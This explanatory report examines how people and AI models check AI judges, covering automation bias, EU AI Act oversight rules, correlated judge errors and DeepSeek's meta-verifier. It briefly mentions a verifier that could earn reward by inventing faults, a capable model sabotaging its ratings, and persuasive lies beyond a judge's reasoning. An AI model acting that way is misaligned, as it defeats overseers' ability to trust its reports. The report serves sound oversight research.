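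In a more recent experiment, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026, *Stuck on Suggestions*) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Their estimates improved overall, although in about 7 percent of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Some of the improvement could come from doing the task a second time, since everyone worked alone first.

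The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. Under time pressure, the experts relied on the AI's estimate more. Wrong advice did not overturn correct estimates more often than it did without time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

AI labels can also help people notice things they would otherwise miss. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) tested AI drafts in a task where people mark the situations that words describe and the roles in those situations. People who checked the drafts produced more complete labels but were not noticeably faster.

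*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own field, while most of the nine used online workers or unfamiliar tasks. This suggests that crowd experiments overstate automation bias among specialists, but the mammogram results are a reason for caution because those readers were also specialists.

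According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely too much on an AI's answers, but they reduce this over-reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An AI judge that quotes the sentence behind its verdict therefore probably helps a reviewer more than one that writes a persuasive argument.

### Should experts only confirm AI labels?

Chrome for Developers recommends that experts correct a model's draft labels to save time, but the evidence that this is faster is mixed. Beck and colleagues cite research in which drafts reduced the time and cost of labelling, but there was no clear gain in either Schroeder and colleagues' experiment or the test on word roles. A draft is most likely to save time when the expert would otherwise have to write a long answer. It can save little on a pass-or-fail verdict, which takes almost no time once the expert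 has read the case.

Labels that a model drafts and people confirm are a poor choice for testing a judge, and using a different model from the judge for the drafts probably solves only part of the problem. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's labels matched Llama 3.1's much more closely (F1 of 0.62) than those of people working without AI drafts (0.47). Labels drafted by Llama could therefore still favour a GPT-4 judge.

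It is safer for people to decide before they see the model's answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a labelling project that kept the labeller's initial judgement independent by revealing the model's answer only afterwards. Comparing the two then showed that labellers had missed some remarks, such as one in Italian that a dish did not look vegetarian.

People can still abandon a correct first answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification and then received advice. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of cases in one group and 3.9 percent in the other. A team should therefore score the judge against the first labels and use the second look only to improve the rubric.

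The order matters less for a reviewer whose job is to reach the best decision on a live case. For that job, a team could test both approaches on cases with known answers and keep the one that leaves fewer errors. In the Hindustan Times piece, Tallam suggests that buyers of an AI system ask whether the reviewers judged the raw answers independently or saw the model's suggestions first.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

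The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. High-risk systems include some of those used in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. An AI judge that grades students' exams could fall under the rule, while one that tests a chatbot during development probably would not.

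Providers must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it malfunctions. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, in the wording published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. myctrl.tools' *Human Oversight*, a summary for companies, also lists the abilities to interpret the output correctly, disregard it and stop the system.

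*Article 14* has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person catches 70 percent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 9 percent get past both. If both tend to trust the system on the same cases, the share could be close to 30 percent.

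These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

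The evidence suggests that people can meet some of these demands much better than others. A provider can supply a stop button and a way to override a verdict, but knowing when to use them is harder. Specialists who have time and an easy way to check the answer can catch many errors, but even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so success in one deployment is weak evidence that another will succeed.

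Awareness of automation bias alone is unlikely to be enough for people to catch AI errors. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, people accepted most suggestions whether or not the screen said they came from AI. This is only a rough test of awareness, because such a label is much weaker than training on automation bias. Article 14 does not require overseers to catch any particular share of errors, so a provider could comply with its wording on awareness without knowing whether awareness helps them catch errors.

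*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible compliance tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that overseers received training and have a way to stop the system. Finding out whether they notice wrong verdicts requires giving them verdicts known to be wrong and counting how many they catch.

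## Who checks the checker

A test that deliberately gives overseers some wrong verdicts needs someone who knows which verdicts are wrong. That person can make mistakes, and so can anyone who checks their work. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an essay on tools that help people work out what is true, describes a "regress problem" of this kind for AI systems that judge other AI systems.

### The regress argument

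The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every checker can make mistakes.
2. A check gives assurance only if someone has checked the checker.
3. Therefore no check gives assurance, because the chain of checkers either goes on forever, runs in a circle or stops at someone nobody has checked.

The first premise, that every checker is fallible, is true, but it leaves out how often each one is wrong. A checker may err once in a thousand cases or once in three. An organisation with a 95 percent target only needs to know that errors are rare enough to meet it.

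If "assurance" in the second premise means certainty, the conclusion is harmless, because no accuracy target requires certainty. If it means good evidence, the premise is false. Suppose two untested labellers decide the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases and agree on 980. If they are equally accurate, better than chance and independent in their errors, each must be right about 99 percent of the time. Their agreement is evidence that both are accurate, even though no third person has checked either.

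But two people with the same misunderstanding could also agree on 980 cases and be wrong on many of them. A weaker form of the regress remains, because someone still has to check whether the two people's errors are independent.

### Checks that end in something other than a verdict

Some verdicts can ultimately be checked against an event. In the FutureSearch question, the F-16s either reached Bulgaria by the deadline or did not. A judge can misread the news about it, but a later checker can compare the verdict with what happened and correct the mistake.

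Other chains end in a program. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares programs that check a model's answer to a maths problem against the known answer. One program tended to lose information when reading answers, such as the exponent in a². Two others had higher rates of both false passes and false fails. The researchers found these faults partly by comparing the results with human judgement, so the programs needed checking too. But anyone can rerun a program and get the same result, and a fault does not return once someone has fixed it.

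A third kind of chain ends in a proof, or in a certificate that a much weaker checker can verify. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the example of a long logical formula. Finding values that make the formula true can be extremely hard, but if an AI supplies them, anyone can check whether they work. In theory, a debate between two AI models extends this to harder problems. With enough rounds, a limited judge could certify answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

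The same paper points out that certificates are of limited use because an AI's advantage over people probably lies less in computation than in knowing facts about the world that people have not learned. A checker cannot confirm such a fact by working through a certificate, and has to observe it or trust someone who did. Certificates also cannot settle whether a chatbot flatters its users too much, because that verdict rests on judgement.

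### What another fallible check adds

Suppose three checks each miss 10 percent of a judge's errors. If they miss errors independently, all three miss only 0.1 percent of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose every check misses the same 5 percent of the errors, perhaps because all the checkers misread the same line of the rubric. If each check still misses 10 percent overall, it misses about 5.3 percent of the other errors.

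| Number of checks | Errors missed, independent checks | Errors missed, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

When checks share errors, a second check removes nearly half of the missed errors and a third removes very little. Adding more checks never brings the total below 5 percent.

The checks' miss rate is the share of the judge's errors that no check catches, not a share of all its verdicts. A judge with 95 percent accuracy makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. If the checks miss 5 percent of those errors and people correct the rest, 2.5 errors remain and accuracy rises to 99.75 percent. Accuracy would fall below 99 percent only if more than a fifth of the judge's errors got past every check.

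Another reply to the regress is that each further layer can be smaller than the last, provided it is also more accurate. In an invented example, a judge errs on 5 percent of cases, the labellers on 1 percent and the experts above them on 0.2 percent. The team labels 1,000 cases, experts recheck 200 of the labels, and a panel rechecks 40 of the experts' decisions. Each layer then adds about 0.7 percentage points of standard error to the estimate of the judge's accuracy. If the labellers erred as often as the judge, the experts would have to recheck about 1,000 labels to keep the same precision.

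However, 40 rechecks are too few to show that the experts err only 0.2 percent of the time. Even if the panel finds no mistakes, the experts' error rate could be as high as 7 percent. The top layer can be small only because the team already trusts its experts, so the chain of checks ends in an assumption, which the team should state in its report.

### How many errors AI judges share

When AI judges check one another, each new judge adds less the more its errors overlap with those of the others. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that pairs of models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Across 349 models on another, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. When both models were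 wrong, more accurate models chose the same answer more often, even if different companies had built them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the overlap between models' mistakes with a score called CAPA. CAPA has the same form as Cohen's kappa but calculates observed and chance agreement differently. Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair. A CAPA of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and higher values mean more similar mistakes. Among 130 models, the overlap grew with accuracy.

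The overlap also biased the models as judges. Nine judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own. The correlation averaged 0.84, and part of it remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

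Newer judges are more accurate but share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of replies from RewardBench, a test set for judges. Each model picked the better reply 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. With that correlation, when one errs, a second errs on the same pair about 60 percent of the time, so using one to check another would expose only about 40 percent of its errors, compared with 90 percent in the example above.

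Small open-weight models made quite different errors from the frontier models, with a correlation of only 0.07. By the same calculation, one of them would expose a little over half of a frontier judge's errors. But a checker also has to be accurate, and these models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so one would also wrongly contradict the frontier judge in about 29 percent of all cases.

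Some of the overlap in the judges' errors may come from wrong reference labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer is marked wrong on that case. If 5 percent of the labels were wrong, three judges with 96.7 percent accuracy and independent errors would get about the same figures as the three frontier judges. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 percent of labels at random and saw little change, but that result is for ten open-weight judges that were wrong much more often. The share of wrong labels in RewardBench may be far below 5 percent, and the researchers do not claim to know why the frontier judges' errors overlap so much.

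Overlap also limits what a panel can add. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made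 their errors overlap more.

Kohli took the majority of 100 people as the right answer, and many items were ambiguous. The overlap was nearly as large on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, so ambiguity does not explain most of it. Kohli also estimates that ten people would be worth four to six independent votes. The estimate assumes people are interchangeable, so it doesn't account for groups who misunderstand the task in the same way.

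A panel can still be worth having. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt counted as about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, and the best model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. The paper takes this to mean that the models collectively know the answer, but with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right about as often.

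Mixing model families is an easy precaution with uncertain benefits. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between judges from the same provider and judges from different ones. Measuring the overlap in errors on cases with known answers is safer than inferring independence from company names.

Panels can also make a result look more certain than it is. If ten judges vote on 100 cases, an analyst might treat the votes as 1,000 separate observations. In up to 28 percent of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, this made one system look significantly better, although an analysis by case found no significant difference.

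### Checking the labellers

Measuring the overlap between AI judges requires trusted labels, so someone has to check the people who make those labels. The most direct test is to hide cases with known answers in their normal work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and recorded each one. Other contractors then reviewed the code for a median of about 50 minutes per example. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than AI models did.

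The choice of known cases affects the result. The planted bugs were harder to find than natural ones and more severe on average. Bugs that reviewers had already caught in normal work were easier to find, so a test made only from those would make the labellers look more accurate than they are. Showing that one labeller is more than 95 percent accurate takes at least 59 hidden cases without an error. If hidden cases make up 5 percent of the work, the labeller has to decide 1,180 cases in total.

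In blind relabelling, the same person labels an old case again without realising it is a repeat. The method does not require cases with known answers. In Zhang and colleagues' study of research ideas, it showed how unstable individual scores were. But it cannot reveal a mistake that the labeller makes both times, and rerunning an AI judge has the same limitation.

A second, independent team can find such mistakes if its members don't make the same ones. McAleese and colleagues gave answers that one contractor had rated "flawless" to a second contractor, who rated only 6 percent of them much lower. They also ran CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to find faults, on a large set of "flawless" answers. People who reviewed the answers it flagged, with its critiques to help them, substantially lowered the rating in 24 percent of cases.

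The comparison suggests that contractors from one pool overlook the same problems, but it exaggerates the difference. The 24 percent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6 percent covers "flawless" answers in general. Some critiques may also have persuaded people of faults that did not exist. A second team should be trained differently from the first and should not see the first team's answers.

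Appeals bring in people who know their own case well and have a reason to dispute a mistake. They can expose many errors: under the Digital Services Act, 30 percent of appeals led to a reversal. But they rarely expose mistakes in a person's favour. A pupil who wrongly passes an exam, for example, has no reason to appeal. Appeals therefore cannot replace a random sample.

Publishing the labels lets outsiders find errors that the original team missed, as happened with the "Nebraska" claim in Rothermel and colleagues' fact-checking data. Publishing each model's verdicts as well as its score lets outsiders study the errors that models share, as Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues did with leaderboard data. One drawback is that developers may train new judges on the published cases, but a team can avoid this by keeping some labelled cases private.

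### When the judge is better than the labeller

In an invented example, a judge is right on 98 percent of 1,000 cases and a labeller on 90 percent, with independent errors. They disagree on 116 cases, of which the labeller is wrong on 98 and the judge on 18. Their agreement rate of 88.4 percent is a poor measure of the judge's accuracy, because a judge with 99.5 percent accuracy would agree with the labeller on only 89.6 percent of cases.

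The labels are still useful for finding errors. The 116 disagreements contain 18 of the judge's 20 mistakes, so an expert with more time could find nearly all the mistakes by reading less than an eighth of the cases. The disagreements would contain fewer of the judge's mistakes if the labeller made more of the same ones.

People can also be better than an AI judge on some cases while being worse overall. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers and an AI judge with web search check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The judge was right on 87.7 percent and individual workers on 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the judge was least confident, it was right on 60.5 percent, while the workers' majority verdict was right on 71.3 percent. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. The true gain may be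 slightly smaller, because the researchers used the same sentences to choose the confidence threshold for handing cases to people.

When the workers also saw the web evidence that the AI had collected, but not its verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent. By a later round, the workers had more practice and their accuracy without help had risen to 82.7 percent. The evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. A team that gives its labellers AI help therefore needs to keep testing whether that help still improves their accuracy.

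The reference labels in this experiment also came from people, whom Jain and colleagues describe as high-quality raters. A judge that is more accurate than ordinary labellers may still be less accurate than careful ones, who can keep testing it. On questions about what people want or find acceptable, a judge may predict the majority opinion better than any one person does, but it cannot be more correct than the people whose opinions define the answer.

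AI critiques are one way to improve labels when the task is too hard for people alone. CriticGPT is the best-known early example. Contractors who used it wrote more thorough code reviews than contractors alone, and reported fewer invented problems than the model alone. Another way is debate, in which AI models argue opposite sides in front of a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested this on ten scientific and technological discoveries and found that only the people benefited. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable about weak AI judges, but it tested them on a different task, labelling a stronger model's answers for use in training. It also cites research on four kinds of oversight game, in which every method worked less well as the system under review became stronger. In Jain and colleagues' experiment,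 showing people two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because the two sides could not reply to each other.

### A trained checker of checkers

The Chinese company DeepSeek has automated much of a chain of checks on mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first had experts score proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they had fatal ones. They then trained an AI verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score, giving it a larger reward the closer its prediction was.

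The verifier could still earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the faults. Experts scored the verifier's lists of faults, and the team used those scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so inventing faults lowered the reward.

On proofs set aside for validation, the average quality score of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's predicted scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those quality scores, and the verifier had been trained to earn them. Some of the rise may therefore come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

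In the last two rounds of training, automated labels replaced human ones entirely. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a fault. If enough confirmed analyses gave the same lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis contained a confirmed fault, the proof received a 1. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement.

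The meta-verifier checks only the faults that the verifier reports, so it can reject a false alarm but cannot find a fault that every analysis missed. A proof with such a fault enters the training data as correct. Running more analyses helps only with faults that the verifier sometimes detects.

Human experts supplied the first scores and later graded the system's best proofs for well-known competitions. They judged that it had completely solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. These marks are better evidence for the whole system than the rise to 0.96, because they did not depend on the meta-verifier.

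### Optimists and sceptics

Shao and colleagues are optimistic that models can learn to check their own reasoning. They argue that people can find faults in a proof without knowing the solution, and that a proof is more likely to be valid if a long search finds no faults. McAleese and colleagues expect AI critics to keep improving while human intelligence does not, and see this as a reason to develop them. They warn that critics could remove some human biases but add consistent biases of their own.

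Sceptics doubt that people will be able to follow the checks. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a human judge may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when both are beyond the judge's reasoning, and proposes a method based on mediation in response. Goel and colleagues worry that people will rely more on AI oversight as models' mistakes become harder to find, even as those mistakes become more alike. Kohli argues that larger panels cannot replace independent evaluation.

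Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary because AI models have unexpected weaknesses, human values change, and a capable model might sabotage its ratings. But they think people may do less labelling and more training and testing of AI raters.

The optimists' case is stronger in mathematics and forecasting, where a proof or an event can expose mistakes that several checkers share, while the sceptics' is stronger on conceptual questions. Forethought asks how anyone would tell whether a new way of explaining a concept clarifies it or is merely satisfying. People are poor judges of this in the moment, so training a model on their approval could make it more persuasive without making it more accurate.

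Forethought frames the regress problem as whether errors shrink or compound as AI systems judge and train one another. In an invented example, the first judge errs on 5 percent of cases, and each new generation learns from the previous one's labels. If each generation repeats half of the previous one's errors and adds new ones on 1 percent of cases, the error rate falls to about 2.1 percent after five generations. If each repeats all of the previous errors and adds the same 1 percent, the rate rises to 10 percent. Measuring agreement between one generation and the next cannot show whether errors are shrinking or compounding, because inherited errors count as matches. A team has to test each generation on cases with answers from outside the chain, and very few conceptual questions have such answers.
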